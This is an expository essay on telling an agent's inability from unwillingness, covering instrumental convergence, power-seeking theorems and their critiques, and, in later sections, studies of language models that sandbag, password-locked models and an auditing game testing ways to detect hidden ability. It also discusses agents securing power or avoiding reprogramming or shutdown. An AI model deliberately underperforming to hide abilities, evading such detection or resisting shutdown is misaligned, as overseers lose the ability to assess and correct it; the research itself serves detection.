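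The original theorem also assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the state, and shows that a less varied set of goals is enough. An earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), shows that an agent that copes with many changes to its environment must have learned what causes what. Richens and colleagues show that an agent does not need to know this much to cope with new goals.

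These theorems strengthen the case for inferring knowledge from success across varied situations, but they don't show whether the agent reasons. Richens and colleagues point out that the policy encodes the world model, but the agent need not use that model for planning. For example, an enormous list of responses covering every goal would also encode the model.

Failure does not prove ignorance either, since an agent may have learned an accurate model and still plan badly. If a robot stands still whatever goal the tester gives it, the tester cannot use this method to find out which result it thinks is more likely. Richens and colleagues make a related criticism of the good regulator theorem, an older result that supposedly shows that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. The "model" in that theorem can be a policy that takes the same action in every state, which they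 do not accept as evidence of knowledge.

### The agent in the lit room

A hypothetical example shows what changing the environment can reveal about an inactive agent. Something sits motionless in a lit room. It may be an inert object, or a capable agent that understands its surroundings and whose only goal is to have light, to stay in place, or never to act.

The tester tries three changes. In the first, the lamp is off and its switch is within reach. In the second, the lamp is still off, but the agent has to solve a puzzle to reach the switch. In the third, the lamp is on again and lights the whole building, but the floor starts to carry the agent away and won't stop unless the agent presses a button.

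| Situation | Inert object | Wants light | Wants to stay in place | Wants never to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Lamp off, switch nearby | Nothing | Presses the switch | Nothing | Nothing |
| Lamp off, switch behind a puzzle | Nothing | Solves the puzzle, then presses the switch | Nothing | Nothing |
| Moving floor, lamp on | Nothing; the floor carries it away | Nothing; the floor carries it away | Presses stop | Nothing; the floor carries it away |

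Pressing the nearby switch reveals a goal but is little evidence of intelligence, since a light sensor connected to a motor could do it too. The puzzle tests ability, and the two rooms are most useful together. If an agent presses the nearby switch every time but leaves the lamp off when a puzzle is in the way, we know it wants light, so its failure is much better evidence that it can't solve the puzzle than failure in the puzzle room alone would be. It might still find the puzzle too much trouble, so the tester should check how much effort it will make for light when the task is tedious but easy.

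The tester can identify this agent by moving the floor, even though it would look inert in any number of dark rooms. Better puzzles would not have helped, because the agent has no use for the lamp.

The columns for the inert object and the agent that wants never to act are the same, and adding rows would not make them differ, because both follow the do-nothing policy whatever happens in the room.

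This applies only to an agent that refuses to act under any circumstances. One that wants to act as little as possible over its lifetime might sometimes act. Suppose the tester tells the agent that unless it presses a button now, a technician will reprogram it tomorrow to dance all day. Pressing the button would save it thousands of movements, so an agent that wants to minimise its actions has a reason to press it. An agent that follows an absolute rule against acting would not.

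### Ten trials without a movement

How much the tester should conclude from repeated stillness depends on how often a capable agent would have moved. Suppose the tester starts with even odds that the thing in the room is a capable agent rather than an inert object. If a capable agent would act in 30 per cent of environments, and the trials are independent, the probability that it stays still in all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 per cent. An inert object stays still with certainty. The probability that the thing is capable is now

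0.028 / (0.028 + 1) ≈ 0.027

or about 3 per cent. If a capable agent would act in none of the environments, it is just as certain to stay still as the object, so the probability is 1 / (1 + 1), and remains at 50 per cent.

| A capable agent would act in | Probability that it is capable after 10 still trials | After 100 still trials |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of environments | 3% | Almost 0 |
| 10% | 26% | 0.003% |
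| 1% | 47% | 27% |
| None | 50% | 50% |

The trials must differ in ways that matter to the agent. Suppose the 30 per cent is the share of capable agents that want light, and that these agents would act in every dark room while the others would act in none. Testing in ten dark rooms is then no more informative than testing in one. A capable agent has a 70 per cent chance of staying still in all ten, so the probability that the thing is capable falls only to 0.7 / 1.7, or 41 per cent. To get near 3 per cent, the tester would have to appeal to other goals as well, for example by moving the floor or changing the temperature.

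The tester also doesn't know which row of the table applies. Suppose the tester thinks that 90 per cent of capable agents would act in 30 per cent of environments, and that the other 10 per cent would never act. After ten trials without action, the probability that the thing is capable is about 11 per cent. Further trials can bring it down to 0.1 / 1.1, or 9 per cent, but no lower, because nearly all the remaining probability that it is capable comes from the possibility that it never acts. This limit depends entirely on the tester's initial estimate of how common such agents are. With an estimate of 1 per cent instead of 10, the same observations would give a limit of about 1 per cent.

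## Judging an agent by the resources and options it gains

To get the agent in the lit room to move, the tester had to guess that it might want light or a fixed position. Guessing would be easier if nearly every capable agent wanted some of the same things, whatever its final goal. In 2025 Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a measure of intelligence based on this idea. She starts by observing that it would be a mistake to call a paperclip maker stupid because it makes no staples. Using universal intelligence can lead to a similar mistake, since it scores every agent by the reward it collects. But a paperclip maker and a staple maker both need energy, and sufficiently capable versions of both would harness the nuclear energy of stars. Taylor therefore roughly defines an agent as intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve goals that help with almost any purpose. Because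 the definition says "tends to", an agent that plans well but has bad luck can still count as intelligent.

### Means that serve almost any end

Taylor took the idea of such goals from earlier work on the risks of AI. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems would try to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently, even if their goals seemed harmless. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, whereas people can have good reasons to file a tax return without feeling any urge to do so. His instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate goals improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, acquiring resources, keeping one's present goals, reasoning better and having better technology.

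All of these have exceptions. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. Bostrom uses it to show that not every agent benefits enough from intelligence to justify maintaining it. The settled animal is incapable, but a tester who first met it then would be wrong to infer that its stillness had always been due to incapacity.

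### What differs between equally intelligent agents

Taylor next asks how agents that are equally intelligent by her measure can still differ. If two agents gather energy equally well, but one ends up making paperclips and the other staples, they seem to differ in their final goals. This reverses the usual order, in which a theorist assumes a utility function and then asks how well the agent maximises it. Taylor thinks the reverse order may suit something like a mouse brain, which may not contain an explicit utility function.

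Her example has three states, called start, left and right. From start, the agent can move to left or to right, and it then stays there for ever. The agent assigns a value to each state and always moves to the most valuable state it can reach. For these values to be consistent, a state must be worth as much as the best state that the agent can move to next:

V(start) = max(V(left), V(right))

Suppose left is worth 3 and right is worth 5. Start must then be worth 5, and the agent goes right. If we swap the values of left and right, start is still worth 5, but the agent goes left. Both versions are equally competent. The values of left and right can be any numbers, so they are like a final goal, whereas the value of start follows from them.

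Changing only the value of start would make the agent worse at getting what it values, and Taylor would count that as a loss of intelligence. Suppose a hallway leads either to start or to a closet worth 6, which the agent can never leave. If someone raises the value of start from 5 to 9, the agent will pass up the closet and end up in a state worth 5.

We can add stillness to the example by letting the agent stay at start. Consistency now requires only that start be worth at least as much as left and right. An agent that values start at 8 will stay there, and its values are consistent. Taylor's method therefore allows stillness as a final goal. But the tester has to know the agent's values or infer them from its choices, and staying at start shows only that the agent likes start at least as much as the alternatives.

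An agent's goals and intelligence may also be hard to separate completely. Taylor imagines agents that wrongly believe in Newtonian physics and want to arrange matter in patterns that happen to form working quantum computers. They would gain enormous computing power without understanding why, so their goal alone would raise their score.

### Counting the available options

Researchers already had a way to measure options without knowing an agent's goal. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, begin with the question of whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even if they have no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared. Empowerment measures this kind of preparedness. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions could transmit to its own later observations. If chance plays no part, this reduces to

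empowerment = log₂(number of distinguishable states the agent can reach)

If an agent on an open floor can step in four directions or stay put, it can reach five squares in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. If walls confine it to a single square, its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death. The definition of empowerment assumes that the agent is free to choose any action, regardless of what it would actually choose. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes the same point about a related version of the measure, which it calculates to score a situation, not to predict behaviour.

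A meditating superintelligence on an open floor therefore has 2.3 bits of empowerment, and a stone has none. The scores differ because the superintelligence has motors, not because it is intelligent. A robot with the same motors and a very simple program also has 2.3 bits. To assign the score, the tester has to know what the motors could do, but learns nothing about how well the agent would use them.

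An agent can also be wrong about its options. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes the control an agent could have from the control it believes it has. If a machine wrongly believes that its only button is disconnected, it could have one bit of control but believes it has none. A capable machine might leave the button alone for this reason, but the tester would have to know its beliefs to discover this.

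In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) use a version of empowerment that depends on what an agent does. For each situation the agent meets, they estimate how much knowing its action helps predict where it will end up, and they average the results. In one experiment, a language model moved around a grid of 25 squares. It scored very low when fixed boxes confined it to two squares, higher when there was a way out, and higher still when it could push the boxes. Across text games, websites and tool-use tasks, the scores correlated strongly with average task performance.

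An agent that always does nothing scores zero on this version because its choices never vary. An expert that always takes the same excellent action in a given situation also scores zero, because its action can be predicted from the situation. An agent that flips a coin to choose between two doors can score up to one bit. Song and colleagues gave their models many different goals, which called for different actions in the same place. The measure is useful for agents that accept goals from the tester, but a low score does not show whether an agent is helpless or single-minded.

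### Agents that want to end or cannot wait

Taylor accepts that some goals lead to low scores on her measure. Her example is an agent that wants to die as fast as possible and so has little use for reserves of energy. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions two similar exceptions, an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible and one that wants to be as unintelligent as possible.

Pursuing the goal of dying can take great skill, even if we might call the goal itself unintelligent. If two machines had this goal, like the self-destroying agents that Martin and colleagues proposed, the better one would stop first. It might have gathered nothing, while the worse one was still collecting tools and spare batteries to help it reach its off switch. A tester who measured what they gathered would rank the worse machine higher.

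Taylor also thinks that a very impatient agent would probably be relatively unintelligent, because it would grab what it could now and not build up energy for later. This follows from her definition, but it is doubtful. Two agents could have the same knowledge and plan equally well, and differ only in how much they care about next year. The impatient one would gather less energy because gathering more would not serve its goal.

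### Would a lover of stillness secure its power supply?

We might expect a capable agent that wants to keep still to first make sure that nobody will disturb it. Bostrom's argument about resources supports this for some such agents. He considers a superintelligence that cares only about what happens in one small region of space. It would still have reason to gather resources from everywhere else, so that it could build defences around the region and computers to work out how best to use it. If resources became easy enough to gather, the agent might go on improving its defences indefinitely, even if its only goal was to keep a room perfectly still.

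In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) prove a result of this kind for a simple model. They divide the world into regions, and the agent adds up how much it values the final state of each. Suppose the state of a meadow can change that total by at most 5 units, and energy from the meadow would let the agent gain 8 units elsewhere without any lasting loss of resources. Every optimal plan then includes taking resources from the meadow. If the energy were worth only 3 units elsewhere, the theorem would not guarantee this.

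The theorem assumes that extra resources can only widen an agent's choices and never harm it. It also assumes that the agent values states of the world, not its own actions. An agent that wants never to act, and so would fail even by plugging in a cable, therefore falls outside the model unless the state of some region records what the agent has done.

| What the agent wants | Would it secure its power supply? |
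|---|---|
| Never to act | No, because that would be an action |
| To make as few movements as possible in its lifetime | Only if this would prevent more movements than it takes |
| To exist and keep still for as long as possible | Yes, if the danger is serious and preparing reduces it enough |
| To keep still today | No, if today's supply is safe |
| A room that stays still | Yes, if its help is needed to keep the room still |

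Survival matters only to some of these agents. A destroyed machine makes no movements, so an agent that wants to move as little as possible has no reason to prevent its own destruction. An agent that wants to exist and stay motionless does have a reason, provided it cares enough about the future.

Suppose this agent values each still day equally, and there is a 1 per cent chance each day that its power will fail for good. If it does nothing, it can expect 100 still days. It could instead give up ten still days to build a better power supply, which would reduce the daily risk to 0.1 per cent. It has about a 90.4 per cent chance of lasting the ten days and can then expect 1,000 still days, so it should build the supply, which gives it about 904 still days on average.

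If the agent is impatient, and each day of delay reduces the value of a still day by a tenth, doing nothing is worth 9.2 in today's terms and preparing only 3.1, so the agent should stay where it is. It would look inert, though the same planner would build a power supply against the same danger if it were more patient.

Bostrom adds that impatience doesn't always stop an agent from expanding. If the agent can already send out probes, it discounts what it would give up to send one in the distant future at the same rate as it discounts the benefit. Impatience is a greater obstacle when the agent has to give up something now.

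A laboratory may also remove an agent's reason to gather resources. If the testers supply reliable power and keep intruders out, even an agent that wants to stay still far into the future has little to gain from preparing. Its failure to gather resources there would be much weaker evidence of incapacity than the same failure in a building about to lose power.

### Ambition and tasks with only one step

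Taylor's measure can confuse ambition with intelligence because an agent with large plans needs more resources than one with modest plans. Bostrom points out that a modest goal does not guarantee modest behaviour. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep recounting them in case it had made a mistake. But this holds only if using those resources conflicts with nothing else the agent values. If it also places a small value on saving energy, it will stop after a few checks, even though it reasons just as well.

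A tester could avoid this problem by comparing only agents with the same goal. But the tester would then have to know their goals, and the proposal was attractive because it seemed to make that unnecessary.

In the discussion of Taylor's proposal, one commenter suggested judging an agent by the range of goals it could successfully pursue. Taylor asked whether a paperclip maker counts as able to bring about a world with few paperclips, since it would never try. She suggested that if we could separate the agent into a part that holds the goal and a part that does everything else, the second part might be able to bring about many kinds of world. This measure is closer to what we mean by capability, but it depends on how the agent works inside.

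Another commenter objected that intelligence is a property of an agent playing any game, whereas gathering resources helps only in games with several turns. An agent that has to answer only one mathematics question, for example, has no reason to save energy or keep options open for later. Taylor conceded that such cases exist but thought that games with many turns matter more, because tasks such as inventing a new technology take many steps. She added that scoring single answers by their accuracy would rate a system that deliberately answers wrongly as unintelligent, which was the kind of result she wanted to avoid. Her reply is reasonable for a measure of long-term agency, but the measure then does not cover intelligence in general.

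### What the theorems on power-seeking assume

Taylor's measure also relies on the claim that capable agents pursue these useful goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates this from the weaker claim that achieving them would help. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent that passes up resources may likewise have recognised their value but had a reason not to take them.

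Thorstad mainly criticises the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is much stronger than anything Taylor's measure needs. The measure is more vulnerable to his criticism of the mathematical theorems that people cite to support that claim. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best known of these theorems in 2021.

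In a simplified case of the theorem, an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room where it can settle in any of three states. We assign four different rewards to shutdown and the three states in the room, and assume that the agent is patient. Of the 24 possible assignments, 6 give the highest reward to shutdown and 18 give it to a state in the room, so three quarters favour staying active. Turner and colleagues prove that, more generally, options that lead to more possible futures are at least as good as options that lead to fewer under most rearrangements of the rewards.

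Thorstad objects that we can infer little about how a given agent will behave from the number of rearrangements. An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, however many other agents we can describe by shuffling its rewards. The count would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with the shuffled rewards, but that depends on how its designers trained it. For example, someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling a decent person's values over these four outcomes favour a crime, but this doesn't make that person likely to commit one.

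The count also depends on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and the room has three, the highest of the thirteen rewards falls in Dreamland in 10 out of 13 assignments. By the same reasoning, most agents should withdraw from the world. If an intelligent agent would disregard the number of states in Dreamland because they are much alike, it might also disregard the number of states in the room, in which case the original argument against shutdown would no longer hold.

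An agent in Dreamland would have chosen the path with the most options, as the theorem counts them. But an observer would see it do nothing, so it would look just like a meditating superintelligence.

In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) notes that the theorem allows an agent that considers shutdown best to seek power by shutting itself down, because Turner and colleagues define power as being well placed to achieve one's goals. He also cites the philosopher Gallow, who finds that if we assume almost nothing about an agent's desires, we can expect only a few shared tendencies, such as keeping options open and leaving less to chance. Gallow does not find that we can expect a general pursuit of power.

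Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier paper with a more general argument. He counts one situation as giving an agent more power than another if it offers all the same prospects and some extra ones, where a prospect is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. He then proves that an agent whose preferences we draw at random, without favouring any outcome in advance, is more likely to choose the situation with more power.

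For example, suppose there are three outcomes, and the agent never likes two of them equally. One door leads only to the first outcome, and another lets the agent choose among all three. A third of the time, the first outcome is its favourite and it has no reason to prefer either door. Otherwise, it needs the second door to get its favourite. If it breaks ties at random, it chooses the second door with probability 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6.

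Tarsney applies this to survival. A living agent can usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing, and it has other options too. But an agent that values stillness may be among the one-third of agents for which those extra options are worthless.

Tarsney acknowledges that real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others. In many cases we can't say which option gives more power without knowing the agent's goals, so his result can't be used to predict the agent's choice. He expects the result to be more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, but a machine in a laboratory has no such chance. His argument supports a modest part of the instrumental convergence thesis, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's question of how likely designers are to produce an agent with a particular set of preferences.

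That question affects even the simplest use of Taylor's idea. Suppose a tester lets a machine's battery run down while a charger is within reach. Many goals would give a capable machine a reason to plug itself in, so the tester doesn't need to guess which one it has. As with the lamp switch, the tester could test the machine's ability by making it solve a puzzle to reach the charger.

A tester might start with even odds that the machine is capable and expect 80 per cent of capable machines to recharge. If the machine then lets the battery run out, the tester should lower the probability that it is capable to 17 per cent. But if its makers trained it to accept shutdown, perhaps only 5 per cent of capable machines like it would recharge, and the probability would fall only to 49 per cent.

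## Telling inability from unwillingness

A machine that lets its battery run down beside a charger may be unable to plug itself in, or it may not want to. The claim that it could have recharged is about something that did not happen, and it is not obvious what would make the claim true. The simplest proposal is that an agent can do something if it would succeed when it tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the conditional analysis of ability and finds a version of it in David Hume, who wrote of liberty that "if we choose to remain at rest, we may", and said the same of moving.

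On this analysis, a meditating superintelligence can solve a puzzle it ignores, because it would solve the puzzle if it tried. Block relied on much the same idea when he distinguished a capacity from a disposition. The analysis appeals to testers because it suggests an experiment in which they get the agent to try and see what happens.

### The red sweets and the missed putt

In 1968 the philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined having a pathological aversion to red sugar balls, perhaps because they look like drops of blood, and refusing a bowl of them. He would take one if he chose to, but his aversion prevents him from choosing to, so he is unable to take one.

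A machine with an unbreakable rule against acting is in a similar position. It might solve any puzzle it tried to solve, but it cannot try. One reply is that Lehrer's character lacks only a psychological ability, and that the conditional analysis correctly describes the other kind. The Encyclopedia objects that our ordinary notion of ability seems to include both. Whether a tester should count the machine as able depends on the purpose of the test. A tester who wants the machine to do a job needs it to be able to try, but one who worries about what it would do with a different goal needs to know whether it would succeed if it tried.

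The analysis can also imply that an agent lacks an ability it has. Suppose a good golfer tries to sink an easy putt and misses. It is false that she would have sunk it if she had tried, because she did try, but she surely has the ability to sink such putts. Defenders of the analysis can distinguish general abilities from specific ones. A trained tennis player without a racquet or court has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability to serve now. The golfer likewise has the general ability, and a tester needs to watch more than one putt to detect it.

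Repairing the analysis has proved difficult. Donald Davidson replaced trying with having beliefs and desires that make the action reasonable, but Lehrer's character cannot have the desire either. Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues proposed in 2017 that an agent can do something if trying some "practically available" action would lead to success. They did not explain what makes an action practically available, which is what is in doubt with the sweets. Other philosophers treat abilities as dispositions, like the fragility of glass, but Vetter and Jaster argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (2017) that this approach has some of the same problems.

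### What would count as trying?

It is even harder to say what trying means for a language model, which may have no will to exert. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a definition that does not require a will. They count an output as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at that task. On their definition, a model can do the task if its attempts reliably succeed under some set of background conditions, such as a certain wording of the prompt.

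They also propose a behavioural test of whether a model is attempting a task. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is trying to add, its answer should change when the tester replaces 23 with 24, and should stay the same when the tester writes "plus" instead of "+". A model instructed to always answer 57 also gets the original sum right, but it still answers 57 when the numbers change, so its correct answer is no evidence that it can add.

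In Harding and Sharadin's procedure, the tester asks a model many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the answers that are not attempts, and scores the rest. If a model refuses 60 of 100 sums and gets 38 of the other 40 right, an ordinary test gives it 38 per cent and this procedure gives it 95. The higher score is fairer if the refusals have nothing to do with difficulty, but it overstates the model's ability if the model refuses exactly the sums it can't do.

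If a model never answers, the tester has to discard every result. The rule that every attempt succeeds is then trivially true because there were no attempts, so it doesn't show that the model has the ability being tested. Harding and Sharadin warn against claims about ability when a model attempts few of the questions, and suggest examining its internal states in such cases. Their procedure therefore yields no conclusion about an agent that never acts.

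An agent that fails on purpose can cause a different error. Suppose a model always gives answers that are one too high. Its answers change with the numbers and not with the wording, so it passes the test for trying to add, but it gets every sum wrong, and the tester would conclude that it can't add. Harding and Sharadin's definition handles this case better than their test does, because "add, then add one" predicts the answers better than "add". But the tester has to think of that explanation, and Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone will never settle which explanation is best.

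The distinction between trying and succeeding helps explain what happens when developers train a model to refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training usually leaves the ability intact and makes the model less likely to try. Their evidence is that a little further training undoes the refusals and that some prompts get round them.

They then imagine training that works perfectly, so that no prompt would get the model to try. We would probably say the model had lost the ability, although it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. This is the problem of the red sweets again. Harding and Sharadin could adopt the repair by Mandelkern and colleagues and measure how available an action is by the probability that the model will produce text that performs it. A model that was certain to stay silent would then have almost no abilities. This measure may suit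 a customer who wants to know what the model will do, but it would mislead anyone who might later retrain it.

### Rats that learned without food

Psychologists faced the same difficulty with animals, which can't follow an instruction to try. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published an experiment in which three groups of hungry rats ran through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every day, and its errors fell steadily. Another group never found food and kept making many errors. The third group found food only from day 11 onwards.

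Macmillan's *Latent Learning* shows that the third group's errors dropped sharply on day 12. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, these rats did as well that day as those that had found food from the start.

The speed of this change is the main evidence. The rats first found food at the end of their run on day 11, so they had been rewarded only once before they ran on day 12. The group that always found food had improved gradually over many rewarded runs. One meal could hardly have taught the third group the whole maze, so its rats must have learned the layout while they wandered unrewarded. Errors in the group that never found food did not drop suddenly after eleven days, so time in the maze alone does not explain the change.

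Tolman called this latent learning. The learning was not completely hidden, since the unrewarded rats had also improved a little. But a tester who judged the rats' knowledge by their errors on day 10 would have badly underrated two of the three groups.

A changed incentive can therefore reveal learning that performance has hidden, but only if the incentive matters to the agent. Tolman and Honzik could assume that a hungry rat wants food. If they had left coins at the end of the maze instead, the third group would presumably have kept wandering, and the experimenters would have learned nothing about what those rats knew. A tester may not know which incentives matter to an unfamiliar machine.

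The tester also has to watch how quickly performance improves. If the third group had needed another ten days to catch up, the food might have caused new learning instead of revealing what the rats had already learned.

### Scoring worse than a guesser

A tester may not need to find the right incentive if the agent is actively trying to fail. Psychologists give forced-choice tests to people they suspect of faking memory loss, deafness or some other impairment. Each question has two possible answers, and the examinee must pick one, guessing if necessary. Someone with a real impairment gets about half the answers right. Someone who knows the answers and deliberately picks the wrong ones gets fewer right. Doing this takes knowledge, just as minimising reward does.

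On 40 such questions, a guesser gets 20 right on average. There are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers, and about 100 million of them contain 8 or fewer right answers. The probability of scoring that low by guessing is therefore

100,146,724 / 1,099,511,627,776 ≈ 0.00009

or about 1 in 11,000. An examinee with such a score probably knew the answers.

The probability that someone with a very low score is faking depends on how common faking is. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 examinees are faking and that 40 of those score 8 or fewer. Of the 900 honest examinees, we should expect 0.08 to score that low, so the odds that a person with such a score is faking are nearly 500 to one.

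In practice, examiners often use a more lenient cut-off to catch more fakers. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that in laboratory studies the tests catch 40 to 60 per cent of fakers and correctly clear about 95 per cent of genuine cases. Among the same 1,000 people, a test that caught half the fakers would flag 50 of them along with 45 honest people, so a flagged person would be only slightly more likely than not to be faking.

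Many fakers escape detection because they guess how the test works. In earlier studies, about 40 per cent of people told to fake an impairment said that they had avoided the right answers, and 45 to 50 per cent said that they had mixed right and wrong ones. If the mixture is truly random, their scores follow the same distribution as those of someone who doesn't know the answers, so no cut-off can separate the two, however many questions the examiner asks.

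But people are bad at being random, and Orthey and colleagues tried to exploit this. They told students to fake red-green colour blindness and asked them 100 times to click the green one of two squares. They analysed the 73 who said they had tried to mix their answers, and compared them with 10,000 simulated colour-blind people.

People who try to imitate chance tend to switch between right and wrong answers too often, about 60 per cent of the time instead of 50. When the researchers compared a faker with a simulated genuine case, counting the switches identified the faker about 69 per cent of the time. For half the students, the researchers also made some squares fainter. This makes no difference to someone who can't tell red from green, but it influenced some fakers' choices. In this group, checking for that influence identified the faker 70 per cent of the time, but counting switches no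 longer worked reliably. Both clues come from human weaknesses, so a machine that answered at random might show neither.

The test also fails when the examinee is silent, because the calculation assumes an answer to every question. If the examiner counts blanks as wrong, a stone scores 0 out of 40. A guesser would score that low about once in a trillion tests, so the examiner would have to conclude that the stone knew every answer. If the examiner leaves out the blanks, the stone has no score.

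Some tests catch people who answer at random, by using questions so easy that even patients with real impairments do well. *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* describes the Test of Memory Malingering, in which an examinee sees 50 drawings of common objects and then tries to recognise them in a forced-choice test. A score below 45 suggests faking, and someone who guessed would get about 25. But examiners can set the cut-off that high only because they know how real patients perform. An unfamiliar machine has no comparison group, and a score of 25 may be the best it can do.

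### Small models that underperform on request

Researchers have tried the same test on language models. Many exams for these models offer more than two answers per question, which makes it harder to score clearly below chance. On 40 questions with ten alternatives each, a guesser gets none right about 1.5 per cent of the time, so even a score of zero is only moderate evidence of knowledge, and the tester needs many more questions. Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020), in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, calculate such probabilities for hearing tests with 2 to 10 alternatives.

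In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) gave three small models from Alibaba, Meta and Microsoft 2,000 ten-choice questions, 500 from each of four subjects. The models answered them normally, then again after being told to underperform deliberately. None of the twelve scores checked, one for each model in each subject, was below the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The lowest was 15.6 per cent.

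The models failed to score below chance for different reasons. Alibaba's and Microsoft's models mostly ignored the instruction to underperform. When Cacioli asked them instead for the answer least likely to be correct, their scores fell as low as 2.4 and 3 per cent, so they could avoid right answers when the instruction was specific. Meta's model, Llama-3-8B, followed the original instruction, but mainly by favouring the answers labelled E and F, regardless of their content.

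In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli moved the answers to different letters. Llama still chose E about half the time. It got 72 per cent right when the correct answer was E, compared with its normal 38 per cent, and only 4 per cent when the correct answer was A. An examiner could notice this model's underperformance by counting how often it chose each letter, even though its total score was above chance.

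This clue might not work for other models. Only one model showed the pattern, after being explicitly asked to do badly, and a more capable model might choose wrong answers based on their content. The experiments do show that a model can score above chance without making an honest effort, as Llama did.

### Locks and passwords

To study sandbagging, researchers need models whose true ability they know. In 2024 van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models could underperform on tests of dangerous abilities while doing well on others. The same year, Greenblatt and colleagues studied password-locked models, which do badly unless a password appears in the prompt. Researchers can use the password to measure a model's hidden ability, then check whether a tester without the password can recover that ability. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on a few examples of good answers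 was usually enough.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. A red team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability, and a blue team had to find out which ones were hiding it. The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. It knew nothing about how the red team had made them.

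| Model | What it really was | Blue team's suspicion before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid its ability on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid its ability on one kind of computer security task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, but less capable than its size suggested | 95% | 95% |

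Before training, the blue team was right only about Oak, and wrongly concluded that Cedar was the one model safe to release. After training, it was right about Cedar and Maple but wrong about Oak. Its percentages may be somewhat exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90 per cent suspicion of each guilty model and at most 50 per cent of each innocent one.

Cedar was hard to catch because the red team had trained it to imitate a smaller model, which made its mistakes look natural. In one example, it had to count someone's musical instruments from a list that included five trombones. With the password, Cedar correctly answered 11. Without it, Cedar counted the trombones as one instrument, miscounted the rest and answered 8. The smaller model was also wrong, answering 6.

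The blue team mistook inability for unwillingness when it tested Yew, a copy of a small, honest model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger. The team already had the original model as a trusted reference, but it still found Yew suspicious, partly because Yew kept repeating commands that had failed. The testers expected a model that looked that big to do better.

### Which methods worked?

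Changing the prompt was a poor way to find hidden ability. The blue team tried sixteen instructions besides the usual worked examples, including Bible verses. Models that weren't hiding ability often improved as much as those that were, and different models responded to different prompts, so the reference model was a poor guide to what was normal. Asking the models to admit to hiding ability did not help either.

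Probes like those used to read the Sokoban network's plans did better. The researchers trained them to distinguish a model's internal activity when playing an honest character from that when playing a dishonest one. Cedar's activity looked dishonest on many tasks, but the blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on this. The probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and failed to detect Oak.

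After the game, the researchers added random noise to the models' internal settings, which might disrupt whatever was holding a model back. On tasks where a model was hiding its ability, its best result with noise was on average about 9 per cent above its usual result, compared with about 4 per cent on other tasks. The difference was too small and inconsistent to tell with much confidence whether a model was hiding its ability.

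The best method was to train a model on one demonstration of a correctly completed task. After this training, Cedar improved so much on so many tasks that the blue team confidently identified it as guilty. The team ran out of time to try the method on Oak's security task, but when the researchers did so after the game, Oak improved by about 35 percentage points. One demonstration removed both guilty models' underperformance, at least on the task demonstrated.

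As with the rats, such a rapid improvement suggests that the ability was already there. But a model can also learn something new from one demonstration. At noughts and crosses, almost any model could reach nearly 100 per cent by repeating the winning moves, because the opponent always played the same way. Oak improved by 35 points, but its password unlocked only 13, so the improvement overstated how much Oak had been hiding. Even Baobab, which was honest, gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions.

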